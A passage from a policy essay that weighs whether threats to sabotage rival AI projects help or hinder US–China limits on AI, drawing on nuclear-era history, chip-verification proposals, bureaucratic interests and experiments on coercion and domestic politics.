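*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. There are few cases to learn from. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, counts only three clear instances of discriminate attacks on nuclear sites: the attack on Osirak, the Allied sabotage of a heavy-water plant in Norway in 1942–43, and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor. It mentions separately the attacks on nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War.

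Because there are so few cases, she offers a hypothesis. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, while one partway to a complete programme could either give up or rebuild. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its officials have invested careers and money in the programme, so an attack is more likely to speed up its work on a bomb. Strikes can also push a programme underground while outsiders wrongly believe the problem is solved.

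If the pattern carries over to AI, sabotage threats between Washington and Beijing look unpromising, because both countries have the skilled researchers and established companies to rebuild. Unlike Iraq's nuclear programme, however, their AI projects depend on advanced chips, which few factories can make. Destroying the chips or cutting off the supply might delay an AI programme longer than bombing delays a state that already knows how to enrich uranium.

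Iran's response to attacks in 2025 is a partial test of the hypothesis. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Within weeks, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left. They returned in August to the power reactor at Bushehr, but by November they still had not visited the bombed enrichment sites, and the IAEA could no longer verify a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran had already been restricting the agency since 2021, after the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement, so the strikes worsened an existing decline in access. They also complicated negotiations, because any new limit on enriched uranium would have to start from a quantity that nobody outside Iran could confirm.

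### What an AI project can hide

A government cannot easily hide the construction of a very large data centre, but a rival cannot learn just from seeing the building whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to distinguish the two using outside signs such as power consumption.

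They also doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres. Improvements in distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, may let medium-sized groups of around 5,000 chips work as one large system. They expect large runs to take place in a few large data centres if there are no restrictions, but a government cheating on a ban would probably use many scattered sites. An agreement therefore creates a motive to hide even without threats, so only the secrecy that threats add should be counted as a harm they cause.

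Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Chips with suitable security hardware could also report their approximate location. But this works only if the first count is complete. A government that already fears sabotage has a reason to hide some chips from that count, and later inspections would then track only the chips it had declared. So a threat made before the count could do more lasting harm to verification than one made afterwards.

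Some of their proposals would ease the trade-off between transparency and security by revealing little beyond whether each side is complying. Chips that reported only their general location would not show a saboteur which building to attack. The two sides could also rerun samples of each other's declared work in a data centre that both trusted not to leak secrets. Another method would limit how much data could move in and out of a group of chips, so that they could serve users but not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code.

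Most of these tools still need years of research, and Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that rival powers both trust "a tall order". Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party that would report only whether a state was complying, but each side would have to trust the monitor to be impartial and keep its secrets.

### Arnold's observability critique

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers applies the problem of observation to MAIM. Spies who watch chips, computing power and data centres, he points out, may miss progress that comes from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which its Chinese developers built for much less than American companies spent on their leading models. It surprised senior American officials and the AI industry in January 2025.

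The DeepSeek episode shows that *s*ₕ may be low for a project that relies more on new ideas than on new buildings. It does not show that threats cause secrecy, because it didn't require a threat. But a threat aimed at large data centres would give developers more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

Arnold adds that progress may come too quickly for intelligence services to interpret, and that the work is spread over many laboratories. He expects China to have the easier task for now, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American analysts can study those without spying. But a frightened government could quickly end that access, without building anything, by telling its companies to stop publishing.

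He expects states to lie about their AI projects as well as hide them. A government that fears sabotage would benefit from spreading false reports that understate its progress. A rival that saw through the deception would start to doubt the government's honest statements too, including any declaration of its chips under a later agreement.

A state that observes its rival poorly can make two errors. It might sabotage a harmless project because it mistook a large purchase of chips for a bid for superintelligence, when the rival only wanted to expand its commercial cloud services. Or it might miss a dangerous project. Secrecy makes both errors more likely, because a state that knows its rival hides things has less reason to accept an innocent explanation for what it sees. Arnold still calls MAIM a necessary starting point, and proposes watching more indicators and agreeing on clearer thresholds.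 More indicators would help only if the rival did not learn to hide those too.

### Resilience without threats

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy might avoid driving rivals' AI projects into secrecy. The United States would make its own AI industry better able to survive attacks and build defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than threaten its rivals' projects. A government that expects to survive an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rivals have no new threat to hide from.

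But spreading computing over many sites, keeping spare chips in reserve and closing networks to intruders would make an American company more resilient to sabotage and its projects harder for China to monitor. Chinese analysts might not be able to tell whether the company was protecting a commercial service or preparing a secret training run. Frelinger and Mueller do not offer their strategy as a way to restrict AI, so this reduced visibility is not a flaw on their terms, but it matters for negotiating limits later.

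The damage to verification depends on how a state protects its AI projects. During the Cold War, fixed silos protected missiles but could still be counted by satellite, while mobile launchers were much harder to track. A few well-defended data centres would be like the silos, hard to destroy but easy to find, so their owner would keep some protection even if it admitted inspectors. Computing scattered among hundreds of ordinary buildings would be more like the mobile launchers, and a government that chose this approach would find it difficult to prove later that it had declared everything.

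## Agencies and companies that gain from a sustained threat

A government that prepares to sabotage a rival's AI projects has to hire people to do it, and so does a government that hides or fortifies its own projects. Their budgets and careers then depend on the threat, and they may resist an agreement that would end it.

### How an organisation acquires a stake

Suppose a president decides that a rival's AI projects threaten the country and orders a cyber command to prepare to disrupt them. The command recruits specialists, buys tools and signs contracts. Its officers soon know more about the rival's projects than anyone else in government, so ministers ask them how dangerous the projects are. The officers have a budgetary reason to give an alarming answer, because a reassuring one would invite cuts. They may also sincerely believe it, since someone who has spent ten years studying a rival's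 worst intentions may find them more plausible than an outsider would.

The bias does most harm when the people who rely on the assessment don't notice it. In a hypothetical example, a senator thinks there is an even chance that a rival is cheating on an AI agreement. A neutral agency would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the rival were cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it were honest, so an alarm should raise the senator's estimate to 90 per cent. An agency that gains from the threat might raise the alarm just as often if the rival were cheating, but 60 per cent of the time if it were honest, so its alarm should raise the estimate only to 60 per cent. A senator who mistakes this agency for a neutral one will think cheating is 90 per cent likely and may vote to abandon the agreement.

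*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes an earlier political step called securitization. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, and the audience accepts that the threat justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules. An exaggerated danger may go through this process while a real one does not. If officials treat a foreign training run as commerce, trade negotiators will handle it. If they treat it as a threat to national survival, a cyber command may handle it in secret, and the negotiators may not know what it is doing. Later scholars, many of them associated with Paris, put more weight on routine work such as surveillance than on dramatic declarations. Their version probably fits cyber operations better, because intelligence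 services can prepare for years without publicly discussing the danger.

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that governments go on paying for programmes that benefit few of their citizens because small groups with a lot to gain support one another's programmes, while the taxpayers who bear the expense are too scattered to organise. In imperial Germany, landowners backed the navy that heavy industry wanted, and industrialists backed tariffs on imported grain. The navy antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia, so the coalition's policy made more enemies than any one group had wanted. Snyder argued that such coalitions also spread convenient beliefs, including the belief that threats make rivals back down. MAIM depends on a version of that belief, which may still be true, but some people have a reason to repeat it without checking.

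### The missile gap and Team B

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1961, when the United States had 57 intercontinental missiles, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had about ten.

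The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the missiles needed to close a missile gap with the Soviet Union, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. In early 1960 its representatives thought the Soviet Union might have more than 800 missiles by 1963. Stuart Symington, a senator and former secretary of the Air Force, reportedly passed inflated figures to John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap. The Air Force's interest doesn't fully explain the overestimates, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and also guessed too high. President Eisenhower had better evidence from spy planes but kept quiet to protect the flights.

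Belief in a missile gap helped to justify weapons that long outlasted it, though it did not block a limit on missiles, because the two governments were not close to agreeing on one. The build-up continued after Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, or that if there was, it favoured the United States. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for the US Congress, notes that the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines with 16 missiles each, and that the commands in charge of bombers and nuclear submarines had broad support in Congress. The United States also had other reasons to want these weapons, including its promise to defend Western Europe, so the false estimate explains only part of the build-up.

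In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outside experts, which became known as Team B, compete with the agency's own analysts. His predecessor had refused to allow this. Team B's best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA chronically underestimated Soviet military power and that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. The report predicted that the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235 by then.

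Team B is weak evidence for the theory that agencies inflate threats to protect their budgets, because the CIA was the target of the exercise and its analysts resented it. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, complained that the panel consisted of people who had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". Its members had reputations to protect more than budgets. Pipes maintained that later evidence about Soviet strategy proved him right. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the two sides were arguing about different things. Soviet war plans were offensive, as Pipes said, but there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war at almost any price. The same confusion could arise over AI, since a Chinese plan to disrupt American data centres in a war would not show that Beijing wanted to attack them in peacetime.

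Someone leaked Team B's findings soon after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election. Opponents of arms control used them against the treaty on long-range missiles and bombers that he signed in 1979. Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Alarm over the findings probably made ratification harder, but the invasion makes it impossible to say whether the treaty would have passed without that alarm.

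### What the Joint Chiefs wanted in 1963

Nuclear testing is a closer parallel, because a ban would have taken work away from particular organisations. Kennedy wanted to stop all tests, but American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, worried that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to lower its guard. According to Medalia, they made their support conditional on four safeguards:

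- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
- better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances that included these conditions. The assurances won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

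The safeguards won consent by protecting most of the nuclear testing that Kennedy had originally hoped to end. The National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop nuclear weapons, because underground tests became routine. In 1971 a Pentagon official credited tests since 1963 with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective. The treaty still stopped most radioactive fallout, a large gain for public health.

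Governments could make a similar bargain over AI by capping the largest training runs and promising developers more money for research below the cap. The cap would still slow developers if progress depended mainly on large runs, but if smaller experiments proved just as useful, as underground nuclear tests did, the agreement would last without slowing anyone much.

### The laboratories and the total ban

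The total test ban that Carter sought would have ended underground testing, the safeguard that had mattered most in 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised in March 1977 that a ban was not in the country's best interests at the time, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). In June 1978 the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the ban, disputed the laboratory leaders' view that the weapons laboratories had to stay open indefinitely.

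In *Banning nuclear tests*, Kincade blamed the failure to ban nuclear tests on several causes, including vigorous lobbying and doubts about ratification. The argument had also shifted from whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating to whether its own warheads would stay reliable without tests. The laboratories were the leading authorities on warhead reliability, so this shift gave them more influence. A debate about AI limits could shift in the same way, from whether inspectors can find hidden projects in China to whether American military AI would remain good enough. The companies that build the systems would then be the main experts on the question.

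The laboratories' position weakened after the Cold War. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests, which President Bill Clinton later renewed. Mother Jones' *Bomb Tribe* (1995) describes falling budgets and staff numbers by 1994, and weapons designers who saw their way of life shrinking. Congress had set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993 to preserve their skills. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* explains that scientists would judge warheads by computer simulation and by experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the three laboratories involved, testified to Congress in favour of the programme's 1996 budget.

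Clinton backed a total ban on nuclear tests in August 1995, subject to six safeguards. One was the stewardship programme, and another was a readiness to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify an essential type of warhead without testing. The United States signed the treaty in 1996.

*The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology attacking the programme, calls it a "political payoff" to laboratories that had successfully resisted earlier bans and were now promised $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Spending on nuclear weapons work had fallen to $3.2 billion in 1995, and the request for 2000 was $4.53 billion. The Cold War average for roughly comparable work was about $4 billion in 1999 prices.

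The article also describes the kind of coalition Snyder had in mind. Production plants in South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee joined the programme, which gave more members of Congress a reason to vote for it. One insider said the laboratories alone "could not pull the train". Arms control groups mostly tolerated the arrangement because they wanted the ban.

Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked in Clinton's White House, told Physics Today (1997) that the stewardship programme did more to preserve the community of weapons designers than to preserve the weapons. Such judgements about motive come from opponents. There was also a technical case for the programme, because a government that keeps nuclear warheads without exploding any needs some way to find faults in them. Medalia reports that Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for stewardship from 1996 to 2008. That was about $5.3 billion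 a year, slightly more on average than presidents requested.

The safeguards won the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty, but not the Senate's. In October 1999 senators adopted an updated version of the safeguards without objection, and Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the ban, said he had no problem with it. But the Senate then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Some of the opponents' arguments came from the laboratories. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*, the former defense secretary James Schlesinger cites laboratory directors as saying that confidence in the ageing warheads had already declined.

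The United States nevertheless kept to the ban informally, and when Medalia wrote in 2009 it had not tested since 1992. This was probably easier because its laboratories were well funded and no longer needed tests. But India cited the stewardship programme as one justification for its own tests, so compensation for an agency at home can look to other countries like preparation to break the agreement.

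### Would preparations for sabotage outlive a deal?

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states expand their ability to attack AI projects with cyber operations, so that they need not use missiles. It also suggests that they could gather information on rival scientists' professional activities. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a cyber command "does not need much excuse" to develop attacks on data centres. They use this to show that the threat is realistic, but it also suggests that the command would keep preparing attacks even after an agreement removed the original reason to do so.

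Hendrycks and his co-authors say the standoff is not meant to last for decades. But they reject a moratorium on AI development partly because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. Militaries may be just as unwilling to give up their means of sabotage.

The 1963 safeguards suggest that such preparations can last for decades. President Ford relaxed the requirement for prompt readiness to test in the atmosphere in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993, thirty years after the treaty. Readiness for cyber sabotage would be more provocative to maintain. An idle test site did not endanger Soviet industry, but a command that wanted to stay ready for sabotage would have to keep breaking into its rival's networks, because a route in stops working once the rival finds it or replaces the equipment. Repeated break-ins would raise *q*, the rival's estimate of its chance of harm if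 it complies. With the earlier figures, the rival refuses to sign once *q* passes about 0.17.

The scale of such work is hard to judge from published budgets. A spending law that Congress passed in July 2025 included $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in support of the Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China. But the targets of such operations are secret, and the money could pay for many things unrelated to AI.

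An agreement could also give cyber commands a new role. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions "joint off-switches" that would let several states halt a project together, and the draft treaty that Abecassis helped write keeps disruption as a last resort against violators. Officers with a role in the agreement would have less reason to oppose it, but they might be too quick to find violations, so it would help if a separate body judged whether rivals were complying.

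### AI companies and the China argument

Weapons laboratories had a fairly uniform interest in weapons testing, but AI companies and their suppliers want different things, and the fear of China can support opposite requests. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a "hands-off" camp that opposes even mandatory testing of AI systems for dangerous capabilities, on the ground that it would slow American companies and let China win. The camp also wants the United States to sell advanced chips to any buyer, including its adversaries. Amodei, by contrast, wants continued restrictions on chip sales to China.

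The arguments often match the interests of whoever makes them. Chip makers gain from open sales, and developers of American models gain if Chinese competitors are short of chips. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued that the United States would lose the race if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. The permission it sought would also save it money. OpenAI disclosed about $1.76 million in federal lobbying spending for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. These sums are small next to the stewardship budget, and the disclosures do not show how much of the lobbying concerned China.

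Amodei's September 2026 essay called for slower AI development, which suggests that companies do not always want to race. But a leading company could gain from a slowdown that also binds its competitors, particularly if chip controls kept Chinese developers behind. Amodei may also believe what he wrote, and his proposal alone cannot show which motive matters more. His company's support for an inspected cap that bound it as tightly as its Chinese rivals would be stronger evidence that he does.

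A sabotage threat would affect these companies differently from a general fear of China, because they own many of the likely targets. A company that expected Chinese sabotage would have to pay for guards, spare equipment and more scattered sites. It might lobby for limits, but it might find it easier to ask the government to pay for the protection, especially if the government is already a customer. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The project would direct chips and top researchers to a government-backed effort, and companies that joined it would have much the same stake that weapons laboratories had in the arms race.

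### Agencies with a stake in limits

Some officials make a career of arguing for restraint. According to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, staff at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, created in 1961, argued in 1965 that a total test ban would discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to another of the Archive's collections, the agency's director, Warnke, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance made the same argument to President Carter in July 1978. They did not get the ban, but they gave Carter advice that the Pentagon would not have offered.

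The safeguards also paid for monitoring. Medalia links them to the laboratories, the intelligence agencies and the specialists who detect nuclear explosions. An AI agreement would need people to count chips, visit data centres and develop ways to check training runs without exposing secrets, and those people would want the agreement to survive. That interest could also distort their judgement. An inspectorate might play down a violation to save the agreement, or exaggerate one to get more staff.

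A more basic objection is that agencies may adapt to policy more than they shape it. The weapons laboratories resisted a test ban for decades, but after Congress stopped the tests they took up the work that replaced them. Senator Jeff Bingaman, whose state had two of the laboratories, told Government Executive (1998) that hearings with their directors had convinced him the country could retain confidence in its warheads without testing, given enough effort and support in Congress. Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, started an initiative to reduce her department's secrecy and, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019), another to have the laboratories cooperate with their foreign counterparts. Leaders who want a limit can therefore offer the affected organisations other work.

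However, the Soviet Union had collapsed less than a year before Congress stopped the tests. Carter faced the same laboratories while the Soviet threat was still strong, and he failed to stop testing. Many other things had changed by 1992, so the contrast doesn't prove that the end of the threat made the difference. It is still a problem for the leverage argument, which depends on the threat of sabotage remaining strong until a deal is signed. During the talks, agencies and companies could point to an active danger, as the Joint Chiefs could in 1963, and demand similarly large concessions in return for their support.

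## How foreign threats affect hardliners in the targeted state

A leader negotiating limits on AI would have to win over people at home, as Kennedy needed the consent of the Joint Chiefs as well as Khrushchev's in 1963. A foreign threat may strengthen the hardliners who oppose accommodation, or it may convince their colleagues that confrontation is too dangerous.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

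Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared international negotiation to a game played on two boards at once. On one board a leader faces foreign counterparts, and on the other the legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers who can block an agreement made abroad. Putnam calls their approval ratification, but it need not involve a vote. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. The idea also fits China, whose armed forces, security services and ministries would have to carry out an AI agreement even if no legislature could reject it.

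Putnam calls all the agreements that a side could get ratified its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strict a limit on AI is. If American senators will reject anything below 30 as too weak, and Chinese agencies will reject anything above 40 as too strict, the negotiators can settle between 30 and 40. If a threat hardens the Chinese agencies so that they reject anything above 25, no deal is possible. If it instead frightens them into accepting anything up to 60, a deal becomes much easier.

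Foreign pressure has sometimes strengthened the people in a government who favour concessions. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it adopted alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed". An official in Japan's finance ministry, which had resisted, attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics".

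Putnam called this effect reverberation and warned that it can also be negative, when pressure produces a backlash. He thought a backlash was more likely if people saw the source of the pressure as an adversary. He also expected foreign persuasion to work better between countries with close relations, and probably better in economic negotiations than in military ones. Both points make sabotage threats between Washington and Beijing look unpromising. He believed backlash was less common than positive reverberation, but partly because governments avoid public pressure when they expect it to backfire. The record therefore leaves out many cases in which pressure would have failed.

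### How a threat can strengthen hardliners

Hardliners gain influence first because the threat appears to confirm their warnings. An official who has warned for years that the Americans want to keep China weak can point to an American plan to disable Chinese data centres. Colleagues who called the warning exaggerated lose credibility, even if the plan would apply only to a narrow class of projects.

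Hardliners who predict foreign hostility usually also claim that concessions are useless. *The Gorbachev Revolution* (Snyder, 1988) describes how Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought the West would be hostile whatever the Soviet Union did, so efforts to relax tensions would only make the socialist countries less vigilant. A threat supports this view if the targeted state expects to suffer however it behaves. But if the threatening government reliably leaves complying projects alone, moderates gain evidence that the hostility depends on their country's behaviour. A believable promise to stop sabotage if the target complies therefore matters in domestic arguments as well as in the target's assessment of its own safety.

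A threat also makes a concession look like surrender, even a cap on training runs that the leader could have presented as a safety measure beforehand. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats. Many Americans responded with the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute", and support for a stronger military grew.

A threat can lead a state to treat AI as a security issue (securitization), which moves decisions from the trade and science ministries to the security agencies. Scientists who know their foreign counterparts may then no longer attend the meetings, and hardliners could block an agreement without persuading anyone.

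The example below uses invented figures to distinguish a change of opinion from a change in who decides. An agreement needs 55 of 100 points of influence. All moderates support it and all hardliners oppose it.

| Situation | Moderates | Uncommitted | Hardliners | Share of uncommitted in favour | Total support | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 35 | 30 | 35 | 50% | 50 | No |
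| The threat frightens the uncommitted | 35 | 30 | 35 | 80% | 59 | Yes |
| The threat angers the uncommitted | 35 | 30 | 35 | 20% | 41 | No |
| It frightens them, but security agencies gain influence | 25 | 30 | 45 | 80% | 49 | No |

In the last case the threat persuades most of the people it could hope to persuade, and the agreement still fails.

Threats also affect opinion in the country that makes them. Putnam notes that leaders often rally their own public to show resolve, as with talk of a "missile gap". This can permanently change attitudes and make a later compromise harder to ratify. An American president who spent a year explaining why Chinese AI projects might have to be destroyed would then have to ask the Senate to trust China to keep an agreement.

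### How a threat can help moderates

Moderates in the target state usually argue that confrontation is expensive, and a foreign threat gives them a specific loss to point to. A Chinese finance official could ask what would happen to the country's data centres if a race led to sabotage. A leader who already wanted limits might also welcome an outside reason for accepting them, as Schmidt did. Putnam expects businesses that depend on other countries to respond more to foreign opinion, so companies with foreign customers may also side with the moderates.

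Putnam recommends that a government direct its threats and offers at people who have not made up their minds, because committed supporters need no persuading and committed opponents will not change. A sabotage threat is hard to direct this way. It endangers AI companies and their customers, some of whom may be moderates' best allies, while the security services stand to gain money and influence from it. Governments are also usually bad at judging each other's internal politics. Putnam found that even the friendly governments at Bonn mostly misjudged them.

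Jack Snyder, who studied self-serving coalitions, considered this choice when he advised Americans on how to treat Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader. In *International Leverage on Soviet Domestic Change*, Snyder (1989) argued that the West could help the reforms, which many people doubted, and cited the effect of the international environment on the politics of great powers over the previous century. His 1988 report advises the United States to avoid intense challenges that might push the reforms in a military direction, and to reciprocate genuine Soviet concessions so that the conciliatory faction could point to what it had gained from them.

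Snyder also advised hard bargaining. He wanted the West to make Soviet membership of international trade and financial institutions conditional on economic changes, and to press for less offensive military forces in Europe. Gorbachev already seemed inclined towards these changes, so pressure for them would help his side of the argument. For AI, this suggests offering access to chips or markets in return for inspections that some Chinese officials already want. Snyder was not considering sabotage, and nobody knows whether threatening to destroy something would work as well as making a benefit conditional.

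The report's account of the Soviet Union in the 1920s shows how domestic factions can use a foreign threat. A war scare in 1927 revived popular fears of foreign invasion, and Stalin's government used those fears to recruit workers for its campaign to collectivize farming. Young militants then exaggerated the danger of foreign subversion, partly to remove older officials who blocked their careers. Stalin created alarm easily, so hardliners may not need a real foreign threat, but an official American sabotage doctrine would make their claims easier to believe.

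Snyder also notes an exception during the Second World War, when Soviet domestic politics relaxed despite an extreme foreign threat. This may be because a government fighting to survive needs help from people it would otherwise repress. If so, a moderate threat that factions can exploit hardens domestic politics, but a very large and undeniable one may soften it.

### Experiments on provocation and resistance

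Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2021), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether coercion can make people more determined to resist. An online sample of American citizens read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. In one version, the Chinese attacked and an American died. Of those who read it, 64 per cent were willing to use military force to back American claims, compared with 40 per cent of the control group. Those who read it also tolerated more economic loss, more military casualties and a higher risk of war.

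Respondents might simply have concluded from the attack that China was more dangerous than they had thought. To check, Dafoe and colleagues wrote another pair of scenarios, in which the planes flew dangerously close and either just missed each other or collided by chance, killing the American pilot. Respondents had similar beliefs about Chinese intentions and capabilities in both versions, but those who read about the collision preferred more escalation (*p* = 0.002) and accepted higher economic costs (*p* = 0.044). The *p* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the collision had no effect, so the evidence on economic costs is weaker.

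A third comparison tested whether any loss makes people want to continue so that it won't have been for nothing. In this version, an American pilot on a routine patrol died in a storm. Respondents were no more determined than the control group on any of the four measures. This suggests that a loss has to come from a confrontation to make people more determined, which supports the researchers' explanation that backing down under coercion damages a country's honour and reputation.

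These results may overstate the response to sabotage, because an attack on an AI project need not kill anyone. Dafoe and colleagues infer from historical cases that coercion is more provocative when it looks aggressive, fatal, disrespectful, explicit, public and deliberate. A covert cyberattack that slowed a training run would probably cause less public anger than a missile that killed technicians. But covert action is not always safer. Americans were outraged when their warship *Maine* sank in 1898, although nobody knew whether Spain was responsible. An unexplained fire at a data centre during a dispute over AI might provoke a similar reaction.

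A verbal threat is closer to what MAIM's proponents recommend. *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion* (McManus 2024) discusses a survey experiment in which Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager varied how aggressively a foreign adversary spoke to the United States. McManus explains that more aggressive rhetoric can backfire because it raises the other side's "audience costs", the domestic penalty a leader faces for backing down. She considers the experiment the strongest evidence so far for this effect.

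Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argue in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023) that threats can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when someone tries to take away your freedom to choose. Their experiments indicate that this reaction can produce defiance apart from any judgement about what the target would lose by complying. If they are right, a government could believe a threat completely, consider the demand reasonable and still want to refuse it.

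Dafoe and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from a large body of research on American wars. Public support usually falls as casualties rise, and the first deaths have the largest effect. A threat could anger people at first and worry them later, when they have to pay for protected data centres or a long confrontation. The air incident experiment measured only immediate reactions, so it cannot show how long the anger would last.

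### Chinese audiences and what surveys can show

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments with Chinese citizens on territorial and maritime disputes, one using an invented crisis and one reminding people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force beforehand, but they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. They also viewed the government more favourably when it justified restraint by promising future success.

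Chinese leaders therefore seem to have some freedom to back down if they avoid specific public threats. A leader could condemn an American sabotage doctrine in general terms, accept a mutual limit and explain that China would be stronger for having avoided an accident. However, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who denounce foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act firmly. So a leader who uses an American threat to gain support may find it harder to compromise later.

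Surveys like these can estimate how unpopular a public concession would be, but not whether a leader would accept that unpopularity, because respondents have no responsibility for the result and know much less than officials do. The Politburo, the small group of top officials in the Chinese Communist Party, does not face competitive elections. Private threats never reach the public, so officials' reactions to them matter more than citizens' reactions. Dafoe and colleagues think that concern for honour and reputation also affects elites, but their experiments did not test elites.

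The experiments apply more directly to the reverse case, in which Beijing threatens American data centres. American voters choose their leaders, so their anger could quickly influence Congress. But none of the scenarios involves AI, and people who fear AI might react differently to a threat meant to slow it down.

### Can hardliners make better peacemakers?

Richard Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist when he visited Beijing in 1972. The phrase "only Nixon could go to China" reflects the idea that hardliners can make peace more easily because voters will not suspect them of weakness. If this is generally true, a threat that strengthens hardliners might still lead to an agreement.

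In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), Kenneth Schultz uses a formal model in which cooperation with a rival is politically risky, because the rival may exploit it and voters may then punish the leader who tried. Hawks have an advantage in the model, since an overture can make a hawk look moderate but may make a dove look naive.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments to test how the public judges leaders who seek reconciliation with an adversary. Respondents gave hawkish leaders more credit than dovish ones for doing so. They also had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and tended to see that hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether the overture succeeded or failed, which should make a cautious hawk more willing to try.

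*The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines the same question for arms control treaties and finds the asymmetry between hawks and doves that the theory predicts. The premium is the extra concessions, often in military spending, that doves have to make to win the votes of hawkish legislators. Kennedy's safeguards and Clinton's stewardship programme look like concessions of this kind. A hawkish president might get an AI agreement through the Senate with fewer promises to cyber commands and weapons builders.

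But a hawk must first want an agreement. Suppose a hawk would seek limits on AI 20 per cent of the time and get them ratified in 80 per cent of those attempts, while a dove would seek them 70 per cent of the time and succeed in 40 per cent of attempts. The chance of an agreement is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent under the hawk and 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 per cent under the dove. With these invented figures, a threat that replaced a dove with a hawk would make an agreement less likely, unless the hawk sought limits at least 35 per cent of the time. Mattes and Weeks's experiments measure reactions to a hawk who has already chosen reconciliation, not how often hawks choose it.

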